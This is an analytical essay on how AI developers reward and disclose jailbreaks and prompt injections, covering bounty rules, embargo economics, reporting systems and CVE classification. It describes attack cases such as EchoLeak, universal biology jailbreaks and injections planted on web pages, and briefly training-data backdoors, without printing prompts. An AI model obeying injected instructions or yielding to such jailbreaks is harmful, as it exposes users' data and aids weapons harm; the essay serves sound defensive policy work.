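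The grader had Claude compare each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning an improved grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Grading this way takes far less human work than having a maintainer read each report, so a flood of entries is less of a problem for a jailbreak prize with a fixed list of questions than it was for curl.

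Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 for a program covering Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The top reward has since reached $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 comparison of developers' rules.

OpenAI has revealed much less about how its prizes turned out. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same prizes, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* cut the list to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the prize, without saying whether anyone had won. The increase might mean that the safeguards had become harder to break, or that too few skilled people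 had applied.

Outsiders can't use these rewards as a price signal without knowing the results. Even an unclaimed prize could mislead them, because the vetted applicants, who must sign confidentiality agreements, may not include the few people who could jailbreak the model most cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours, with about $900 of work, in the same month that OpenAI opened its $25,000 bounty for that model. The institute's jailbreak may not have met the bounty's terms, which covered particular biology questions in one application.

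In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks but pays for prompt injections that hijack an assistant at least 50% of the time. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn of the news site Digit. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that OpenAI had rewarded only six reports and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. It argues that the 50% threshold is far too high.

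The threshold makes reports easy to check. If an injection works 5% of the time, a tester would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. But an attacker could place the same injection on a web page that 10,000 assistants read, and hijack about 500 of them. OpenAI considers less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't due to chance. A better rule might multiply the success rate by the likely number of victims and the harm to each, and require the finder to supply enough test runs to support the claimed rate.

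The largest recent prize fund was for a contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 prompt-injection competition sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI. Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. A contest caps what sponsors spend however many attacks succeed, and it can attract many people to the same problem at once. But it gives nobody a reason to report a flaw discovered after it closes, so it can't replace a standing bounty.

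Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking modern agents takes more technical skill than fooling the chatbots of 2024, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The best performer in the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Entrants there broke some Chinese open models within minutes, but usually needed many hours, up to about a day, to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If fewer capable people enter, the rate of successful attacks may be low partly for that reason.

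### OpenAI's $172,000 reward

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the top payment in its security bounty to $172,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes rewards for vulnerabilities in the company's software and mentions none for jailbreaks or other ways of getting a model to misbehave. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. Bonuses for clear reports and for repeat finders make up the rest of the $172,000.

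ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported in March 2025 that the company had already raised its base maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. OpenAI's highest advertised prize for a universal biology jailbreak is half of that $100,000, and its top reward for hijacking an agent is less than a tenth of it.

Anderson's argument about incentives may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI would suffer much of the harm from a break-in to its own servers but little of the harm from a jailbreak. Software flaws also have other buyers, which pushes up what a vendor must pay. A third reason is that an engineer can use a reliable demonstration of a software flaw to isolate and repair it, so OpenAI knows fairly well what it is paying for.

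### The same hundred submissions under three rules

A developer that wants to pay for jailbreaks has to choose what to count. Suppose it receives 100 prompts that each produce a harmful answer. Seventy are versions of technique A, which is universal. Twenty use technique B, which works on a few related requests. Nine use technique C, which the developer already knew about. One uses technique D, which works on only one request, but the answer would seriously help someone make a weapon.

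| Rule | Prompts paid | Total cost | What the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for each working prompt | 100 | $50,000 | A seventy times, B twenty times, C nine times and D once |
| $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | 1 | $25,000 | A |
| $10,000 for each new technique | 3 | $30,000 | A, B and D |

Paying for each prompt is the worst of these, because people would soon send more than 100. If one in 20 rewordings of A works, and each trial costs about $3.65, as in FAR.AI's search on Grok 4.5, each further success costs about $73 and earns $500. A language model could keep producing them until the developer ran out of money or changed the rule. The finder of D, the most dangerous result, would get the same $500 as someone who changed a few words in A.

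The universal prize avoids this and has a fairly objective test. But the person who found D gets nothing and may not report it, even though a single answer about weapons could matter more than a technique that works on dozens of milder requests. OpenAI's biology programmes help somewhat by allowing smaller, discretionary awards for partial wins, but finders can't count on these, so they are a weaker incentive than a published price.

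Paying for techniques looks best in the table, partly because the example states which prompts belong together. Real judges would have to work that out. If they split A into four techniques, the bill rises to $60,000, more than under the first rule. If they wrongly treat D as a version of A, D's finder gets nothing. Researchers will argue that their own work is new.

A developer could judge novelty more easily by adapting MITRE's test of independent fixes. It would retrain a test classifier on the submissions it had already accepted, then try the next submission against it. An attack that kept, say, at least half of its success rate would count as a new technique. Going by Peng and colleagues' results, near-duplicates should usually fail this test.

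This rule also has problems. The result would depend on the training method, the 50% threshold is arbitrary, and retraining for every submission would be expensive, though the developer could do it weekly. A finder could also study the new classifier and alter A just enough to pass. Perhaps the developer should pay for that anyway, since it would show that the fix was less durable than it seemed. Combining this rule with a separate reward for severe answers would cover D.

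When several people find the same flaw, most bounties pay only the first finder. This encourages quick reporting but wastes everyone else's effort and lowers *π*. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that policies that reduce duplicates can still leave the vendor worse off.

If five people independently submit the same technique in a month, attackers will probably find it too, and the developer should fix it soon. The developer also needs these overlaps to estimate how many techniques remain undiscovered. It might therefore be worth paying a small amount, perhaps $200, for an independent duplicate if the finder can show dated notes of the search. Without some proof of independence, people would copy each other and share the money.

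### What a jailbreak would sell for

Vendors of phone software compete with brokers that buy exploits for governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a method of breaking into iPhones. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025, and bonuses can take it above $5 million. Brokers may pay less than their advertised maximum, and some of the payment may depend on how long the exploit keeps working.

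No broker appears to publish a comparable price list for jailbreaks, but criminals do sell access to models that comply with harmful requests. In 2023 the security firm Netenrich found a service called FraudGPT selling for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) studied 212 such services. Some used uncensored open models, and others sent jailbreak prompts to commercial ones.

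Selling a service makes more sense than selling the prompt. A buyer who has seen a prompt can copy or resell it, and each extra user makes the developer more likely to notice it. A service can keep the prompt hidden and replace it when it stops working. These subscription prices are poor evidence of what a technique itself is worth, since customers also pay for convenience and a steady supply of working prompts.

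A rational buyer will pay no more for a flaw than its extra value until someone fixes it or the cost of finding another that does the same job, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example of a leading model that was only slightly better than an open one, a jailbreak was worth an extra $615 over 50 uses. Somebody with FAR.AI's tools could find one for Grok 4.5 for about $58, and so would pay no more than that. A buyer without those tools or skills might pay up to $615, which fits with criminals selling jailbreaks to amateurs.

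Suppose a phone exploit is worth $10,000 a day to a spy agency and lasts a year, for a total of $3.65 million. To look for its own, the agency would need six specialists at $300,000 each, and they would have an even chance of success, so the expected cost of finding one is $3.6 million. The agency might therefore pay a broker nearly that much. If the phone's maker could detect the exploit and fix every phone within five days, the exploit would be worth only $50,000, however hard it had been to find.

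A jailbreak of a hosted model is usually harder to keep secret than a phone exploit, because each use passes through the developer's servers, where staff can study it. A phone's maker sees much less of an attack. Some jailbreaks could still fetch high prices. A universal biology jailbreak for one of the best-defended models would be scarce, and a state or a well-funded group might want it badly. A prompt injection that could quietly take over a popular assistant would give the attacker other people's data, so it should sell more like a software exploit, though at a lower price because the developer can quickly fix the flaw for everyone at once.

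Few serious buyers compete with the developer for most jailbreaks. The developer faces more competition from people who post their successes online for fun, and from better-paid work. If a skilled researcher charges $150 an hour and expects a one-in-ten chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 prize, the expected payout is $5,000, enough to cover about 33 hours of work.

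## Who is told, and when

A developer that pays for a jailbreak usually also requires the finder to keep it confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic require entrants in their weapons-related bounty programmes to sign confidentiality agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements have no end date.

Software researchers usually agree to keep a flaw secret for a shorter time. Under coordinated disclosure, they give the vendor an embargo, a period of secrecy in which to make a fix, and then publish the details. The embargo keeps attackers from learning about the flaw while users are unprotected, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

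### Why an embargo should end

Arora, Telang and Xu make the economic case for a deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor saves money by patching later, but attackers may find the flaw on their own before the patch is out. Because the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy makes delay more expensive for the vendor, since attacks increase once the details are public.

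An invented example shows why the length matters. Suppose a patch costs $8.1 million divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a 90-day patch costs $90,000 and a 30-day patch costs $270,000. Users lose an average of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, and $50,000 a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of those losses and releases the patch on the day that costs it least.

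| Details become public | Vendor releases the patch | Total cost to vendor and users |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 285 | $313,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $180,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 40 | $744,000 |
| At once | Day 40 | $2.2 million |

The 90-day deadline cuts the total by about 40%, because the vendor finishes just in time. With a 30-day deadline, the vendor would rather be late than pay for so much haste, and users bear most of the cost. (The example ignores the weeks that owners take to install a patch.)

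There is some evidence that vendors respond this way. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang estimated that publishing a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But a plot of their data for 2001 to 2003 in The Shape of Code (2016) did not show the expected faster patching of publicly disclosed flaws. A simple plot can mislead if finders keep the worst flaws private and vendors fix those first. Still, the size of the estimated effect probably depends on how well the analysis adjusts for such differences.

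### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero team has the best-known deadline, which gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. If the fix now arrives within the 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users can install it first. If not, it publishes on day 90. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within 14 days of the deadline may get an extension, but the team still publishes the details by day 120. Vendors get seven days to fix flaws that are already under attack.

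By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 reported flaws under this policy. We can't tell from that figure what they would have done without a deadline. But the team also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports typically cover only one of the several flaws an attacker must combine, and that turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of skill. It says anyone with that skill could usually find another flaw.

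In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now announces the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, with no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to customers. With early notice, those phone makers know to ask for the fix. The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Project Zero listed flaws it had reported to Apple four days earlier, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

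These rules suit flaws that one vendor can fix permanently and that users need to know about. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often don't meet both conditions.

### Several vendors, or none

Someone who finds a jailbreak technique that works on five companies' models has five companies to notify, and each can fix only its own models. If each company has a 95.5% chance of finishing on time, as in Project Zero's record, and the chances are independent, all five would finish on time in 79% of cases. With ten companies, all would finish on time in 63% of cases. The finder must either publish while some models are still exposed or wait for the slowest company.

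Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processors from several manufacturers. This was one of only ten exceptions to its disclosure deadlines in 2,103 cases. But if a jailbreak affects a model with open weights, no embargo is long enough for every copy to be fixed, because anyone can keep running the old version.

It can be hard to decide whose flaw a prompt injection exploits. The model's developer, the company that built the assistant and the maker of a connected tool may each be able to reduce the risk, and each may think another should do it. EchoLeak was a relatively simple case because Microsoft ran the whole assistant.

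Reports often lack the details needed to decide who should be told. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that a useful report identifies the model, its version and how the user reached it. Claude, for instance, is available on Anthropic's website, through an interface for programmers and inside other companies' products. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

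### After the fix

Publishing a software flaw gives attackers little help against systems that have already been patched, unless the patch was incomplete. A published jailbreak may stay useful for longer after a fix, because attackers can alter it. In Peng and colleagues' tests, retrained classifiers blocked altered versions of an attack less reliably than the original.

FAR.AI's leaderboard suggests that publication can help attackers, since attacks assembled mostly from public material still broke two of the four leading models. But the other two resisted the attacks, and their developers could have studied the same material. Publication seems to have helped attackers against companies that did not make good use of what was published.

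Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws is also weaker when applied to a complete jailbreak prompt. A reader can paste the prompt into a chatbot without knowing why it works, whereas an attacker who reads an account of one browser flaw still has weeks of work to do. The closest equivalent to that account would be a description of the general jailbreak technique without the prompt, and even that might be enough for an expert to write a working one.

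Prompt injections fall somewhere between software vulnerabilities and jailbreaks. Researchers could safely describe the filter gaps in Copilot once Microsoft had closed them, but it may not have been safe to publish the wording that got past its classifier. Publication also didn't stop the problem from recurring, since EchoLeak was a variant of known attacks.

### Who needs to know

Server owners had to learn about the React2Shell flaw to update their software. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so hearing about a jailbreak doesn't protect them, and the eventual victims have probably never used the model. Publication still lets competitors check their own models, customers and regulators see how quickly a developer responds, and other researchers build on the work. None of this requires the working prompt, and most of it can wait until after a fix.

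Users can respond to a prompt injection warning before a fix exists. A company can disconnect an assistant from email, stop it from sending data out, or require a person to approve each action. This makes an early warning more useful than it is for most software flaws. The warning need only identify the product and the risky combination of permissions.

A sensible policy would therefore tell the public early about a serious prompt injection that has no fix, with advice on limiting the damage. If a jailbreak gets a model to help with weapons, the policy would tell the developers and perhaps the government at once, and could tell everyone else later.

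### What AI companies accept

Most AI companies have no policy that makes such distinctions. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and found that 96 of them (36%) had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% of the 264 explicitly mentioned AI flaws.

Among the policies that did, acceptance depended heavily on the kind of flaw.

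| Kind of flaw | Mentions that include it | Mentions that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Confident false statements | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and the study's 27% for jailbreaks is three mentions out of eleven. Some companies also accept more than they advertise. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had no AI terms in its policy but had patched prompt injections that let attackers run code. Still, the pattern fits Anderson's argument about incentives, because companies almost always accept reports of flaws that would make them lose their own data or intellectual property, whereas the eight exclusions of jailbreaks concern a harm that falls mostly on outsiders.

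Google gave two reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its reward programme. It said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be infeasible. The first reason is correct in the usual security sense, since the user has not reached anyone else's account, but it ignores what the user may do with the answer. The second is probably true, but it applies equally to prompt injection, which Piao and colleagues found to be in scope much more often.

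Google directs people who find a jailbreak to feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but could not describe the method used to get it. They received no acknowledgement. Another form, for illegal content, had a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action.

When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Google's Project Zero publishes the details and treats the flaw as an ordinary bug, reasoning that a vendor who sees no security problem has no grounds for secrecy. If outside researchers applied this rule to Google's Gemini model, they could publish every jailbreak that Google refused to treat as a vulnerability. Publishing the most dangerous ones would be bad, which suggests that a developer that wants secrecy should at least offer a way to report jailbreaks privately.

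SpaceXAI offers an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

### Legal protection

A researcher also needs to know that reporting a flaw will not lead to a lawsuit or a closed account. Many software vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that do not. Of all 264 companies, including those with no policy, only about a fifth offered this protection.

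A developer's safe harbour promises may not cover jailbreaking. A researcher has to break the developer's usage rules to test whether a model will give harmful help, and a safe harbour attached to a security programme may not apply to tests that the programme excludes. The safest course for a cautious researcher is then to test nothing or report nothing, while attackers are not deterred by the rules.

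Some evidence is illegal to hold, whatever a developer promises. The clearest example is sexual imagery of children, including model-generated images. A researcher who attaches such an image to a report may commit a crime by sending it, yet few of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on this.

### What a finder signs away

Anthropic's confidential bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

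Someone who finds a technique that works on both companies' models may therefore have to choose which company to tell. The bounty encourages the finder to take one company's prize and leave the other exposed. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement when they may not be paid. Some skilled people evidently share her doubt, and many jailbreakers publish on X instead.

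Anthropic has more open rules for jailbreaks that get the model to help with hacking. After the government's order against Fable 5, it opened a channel for them on HackerOne. Anyone can submit without signing a confidentiality agreement, report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, although Anthropic has warned that people might sell jailbreaks to criminals if they lack well-paid legitimate channels.

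Agreeing on timing with a vendor is weaker than setting a deadline. In its bug bounty policy on HackerOne, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else. A company acting in good faith will confirm promptly, but a slow one can delay publication by not replying. Project Zero adopted deadlines because of this problem.

Jailbreakers who avoid these channels leave the public with claims that are hard to judge. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as evidence of bypassing its safeguards. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of those safeguards. In July, Pliny was said to be withholding a technique that worked on all major models. If the claim is true, withholding the technique from the public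 was responsible, but developers still need to receive it before they can act on it. If the claim is false or exaggerated, outsiders cannot show that without seeing the technique. An independent body that could test it privately would help in both cases.

### The developers' case for secrecy

AI developers have better reasons to keep flaws secret than most software vendors do. A person with no skill can use a jailbreak immediately, a modified version can still work after the fix, and the same jailbreak can work on a competitor's model that hasn't been fixed. If one answer could help somebody make a weapon, even a short period of exposure may be too long.

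Developers also have reason to worry about how outsiders will respond to an accurate report. The government acted against Fable 5 before Anthropic had finished testing how much Amazon's technique added to an attacker's abilities. A developer that expects this to happen again will want time to assess a report before anyone else hears of it.

Other reasons benefit the public less. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks because a plaintiff could later use the record to show negligence. By that reasoning, it can be safer for a developer to leave a report unread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that the company worries about liability, but not that it has ignored any report.

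Secrecy also protects a developer's reputation. A company that advertises how well its model resists attacks would prefer that successful attackers not speak to the press.

The two sides agree more on the main issue than the argument about confidentiality suggests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and to warn governments and other affected developers sooner. A sentence such as "this model had a universal jailbreak for biology, which the developer fixed in 12 days" would probably not help an attacker much.

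### One report, many recipients

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, one of several suggested replacements for the present arrangements. Under this scheme, a developer first publishes a fuller account of what its model is for and how it should behave. A flaw is any departure from that account, so a report need not fit the definition of a security vulnerability. An independent panel settles disputes, and the scope can expand when people report problems the developer had not considered. Developers would find it harder to dismiss a report as expected behaviour, though they could still leave themselves room to argue by writing a vague account.

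*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a workshop on outside testing. It calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone it concerns. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure.

The 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey ask a finder for between 7 and 53 pieces of information. Three allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organisations in some way. The survey found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more.

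FLARE-AI replaces this with a single form that has six required fields and up to 30 in all:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
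2. The form then shows only the questions that fit the case and produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
3. The system suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them or simply downloads it.

One place to send reports is CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software flaws since 1988. Its staff will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure among the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This could help most with prompt injections, since the centre is used to handling flaws that affect a chain of suppliers.

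At its launch in July 2026, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. There is no evidence yet that it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also can't make developers act on the reports they receive, so SpaceXAI may still ignore a report that it would have ignored as an email.

Sending a report to more recipients increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 18% with twenty. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, so FLARE-AI keeps no central store, but recipients' copies could still leak.

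Whether to tell one more developer depends on a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find the technique anyway, *L* the loss that a warning to this developer would then prevent, *ℓ* the chance that the developer leaks it, and *D* the damage a leak would do across all models. Telling the developer is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *ℓ* × *D*

Suppose *p* is 20%, *ℓ* is 1% and *D* is $5 million. If a warning would prevent a loss *L* of $1 million, it is worth $200,000. That exceeds the expected leak cost of $50,000, so the finder should give the warning. For a small developer whose model few attackers would target, *L* might be $100,000, which makes the warning worth only $20,000. That developer could instead receive a general description of the technique or an updated classifier that blocks it.

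### A clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a permanent organisation to make such decisions. It would take reports year-round, check who is submitting them, and grade them against a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant parts of government at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

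This would remove the need to choose one developer to tell. It would also create a dated record outside the developer's control, so a developer could no longer keep a report out of court by ignoring it. Developers who fear liability may therefore refuse to join. A law could reduce that fear by counting a prompt response in the developer's favour.

By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo, even when the flaw affects them, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower releases and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A clearing house for jailbreaks would face the same problems, and its material would be easier to misuse. It would probably need to keep full prompts in one secure place, let developers test their models there, and send out as few copies as possible.

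A body funded by the companies it grades may also grade them leniently. Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks, and Gleave, who runs an organisation that tests models, helped write the proposal and have relevant interests too. They have the experience to know what is wrong with the present system, but a clearing house that paid finders should probably not let finders or developers control the grading.

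Some of this could begin sooner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share information about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use it, which would be an easy way to find out whether competitors warn each other.

### A deadline without the prompt

A clearing house would still need some way to hurry a slow developer. It could not credibly threaten to publish a working jailbreak for biological weapons, because carrying out the threat might be worse than the delay. It could apply pressure more safely with notices like Project Zero's early ones, announcing the date a developer received a report, the general type of harm and the deadline, and later whether the developer met it. Attackers would learn little from these notices, because they already assume that jailbreaks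 exist.

A shorter deadline does less harm if missing it doesn't give attackers the details of the flaw. In the earlier example, publishing the details after 30 days brought the patch forward to day 40 but raised the total cost to $744,000, because attackers could use the details for ten days. Suppose instead that the developer's lateness is all that is announced, and that this costs the developer $5,000 a day in lost business. The developer would still finish the patch on about day 40, but users would go on losing $1,000 a day instead of $50,000. The total would be about $243,000, not counting the lost business.

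The announcement would need an honest definition of "fixed", because a technique that worked 80% of the time might still work 2% of the time after retraining. The clearing house could run the same repeated tests as a study of fix durability and publish the technique's success rate before and after the fix.

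## Identifiers, databases and severity scores

Public notices about software flaws usually identify them by CVE number. The entry for React2Shell, CVE-2025-55182, lists the affected versions of React's server packages, such as 19.2.0, and links to React's notice, which lists the repaired versions, such as 19.2.1. A company can check the entry against an inventory of its software, normally with an automatic scanner, and learn within minutes whether it has the flaw and what to install. If its hosting provider and a security firm both send warnings with that number, the company also knows that both warnings are about the same flaw.

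A large organisation may get thousands of matches and can't fix them all at once, so it needs some way to choose.

### Deciding what to fix first

CVSS rates how easy a flaw is to reach and how much damage it could do. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. A flaw scores 7.5 if anyone on the internet can use it without logging in and without a victim clicking on anything, and it exposes all of a system's data but lets the attacker change nothing. Ease of attack contributes 3.9 points and damage 3.6. If another analyst decides that the attacker can also make small changes, and that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, the score becomes 9.3. EchoLeak received both scores, one from Microsoft and the other from the National Vulnerability Database.

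Severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a society for computer scientists, which found that choosing flaws by CVSS score alone was equivalent to picking them at random. In the 2026 figures, about 560 of every 1,000 recent records carry a critical or high rating, and attackers exploit about 14 of the 1,000. A company that fixes all 560 will fix at least 546 flaws that nobody attacks. Even if severity were unrelated to exploitation, the 560 would include about 8 of the 14 by chance.

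The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is meant to fill this gap. It estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days, using more than 1,400 inputs, including attacks that security firms have observed. According to Resilient Cyber, version 3 can cover the same risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the work, which in this example would mean about 70 repairs instead of 560. But EPSS does not account for how sensitive the data on the vulnerable server is.

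CISA's list of exploited flaws is less prone to error because it includes only confirmed cases, but confirmation comes late. CISA added React2Shell two days after its disclosure, when attackers were already exploiting it.

CISA no longer bases federal patching deadlines on CVSS scores. Its directive BOD 26-04 replaces them with a decision framework called SSVC, whose factors include whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack. Resilient Cyber advises combining all these tools with knowledge of one's own systems, since each leaves something out.

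They also all depend on complete records. A scanner cannot match a record that lacks a list of affected versions, even if the flaw is serious. The institutions that keep the records are under strain. In February 2024, NIST fell behind on adding scores and product details to the National Vulnerability Database, and a large backlog built up. In April 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE to run the CVE programme came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. The number of new records more than doubled in 2026. Resilient Cyber still describes the data that SSVC needs as incomplete.

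### NVIDIA's objection

Adding jailbreaks to this system would give it more to do, and some people think they don't belong there. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model is a file of numbers, and that the weaknesses lie in the software that loads the file and gives people access to it. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model a CVE:

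1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

It predicts that the answer to both questions will almost always be no. Its main analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker query it. Likewise, if someone copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, the service should have limited the queries or returned less detail. If malicious code runs when a program loads a model, the cause is an unsafe file format, and converting the file removes the risk.

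NVIDIA allows one exception, for backdoors that an attacker plants by tampering with training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the finished model misbehave. The poisoned weights are a particular file that people can identify and replace, so a CVE might be useful, although NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from are often a better remedy. Such a backdoor also largely meets the four tests for a discrete flaw, at least for a buyer who can get a clean copy of the model.

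The first question isn't fully neutral, because NVIDIA treats a model's function as applying its parameters as trained, and by that standard no jailbreak could be a failure. A developer that spent months training a model to refuse clearly intended a narrower function. The SQL analogy also has a weakness, because programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but nobody has an equivalent for jailbreaks. NVIDIA's advice therefore leaves the problem with people who often can't retrain the model or even inspect it. NVIDIA's rule would also exempt the models it publishes itself, though not the large amount of other software it publishes.

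Still, the CVE definition supports its conclusion, because someone who persuades a chatbot to explain a weapon has not read anyone's private data or taken a service offline.

### Three flaws, two questions

The argument works well for some AI flaws and less well for others.

| Flaw | Does it violate a security property? | Would an identifier help someone fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| An injection flaw in a product | Yes | Yes, if customers install the product |
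| A jailbreak of one model version | Usually not | Sometimes |
| A technique that works on all models | Usually not | Not by itself, but a shared name would help developers test |

The LlamaIndex flaw, which let a malicious database query create files on a server, is an easy case because the fault was in ordinary code and companies running the toolkit needed to know which version to install. EchoLeak also counts as an application flaw under NVIDIA's rule, but Microsoft had already repaired it centrally, so its CVE was mainly a public record that customers had been exposed.

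The first and second questions can have different answers when a jailbreak affects only one version of a model. FAR.AI's expert found universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, so a business still using the older version could act on an entry by upgrading. An attacker would prefer the older version, so the safest response is for the developer to withdraw it.

When a jailbreak technique works on every model, a separate CVE for each model would repeat the same information dozens of times. Software security has a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration, for kinds of weakness such as SQL injection, while CVE records individual cases. Naming a technique lets developers check whether their own models are vulnerable to it, even if no fix is provided.

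People who want AI flaws catalogued can therefore accept much of what NVIDIA says about CVEs. Cattell and colleagues' wider definition of a flaw does not require a security violation. Outsiders can't reproduce a hosted model's old flaw after a fix, so a buyer can learn that it existed, and how long the developer took to deal with it, only if somebody recorded it at the time. NVIDIA's worry about diluting the CVE list is a reason to list AI flaws separately rather than not at all.

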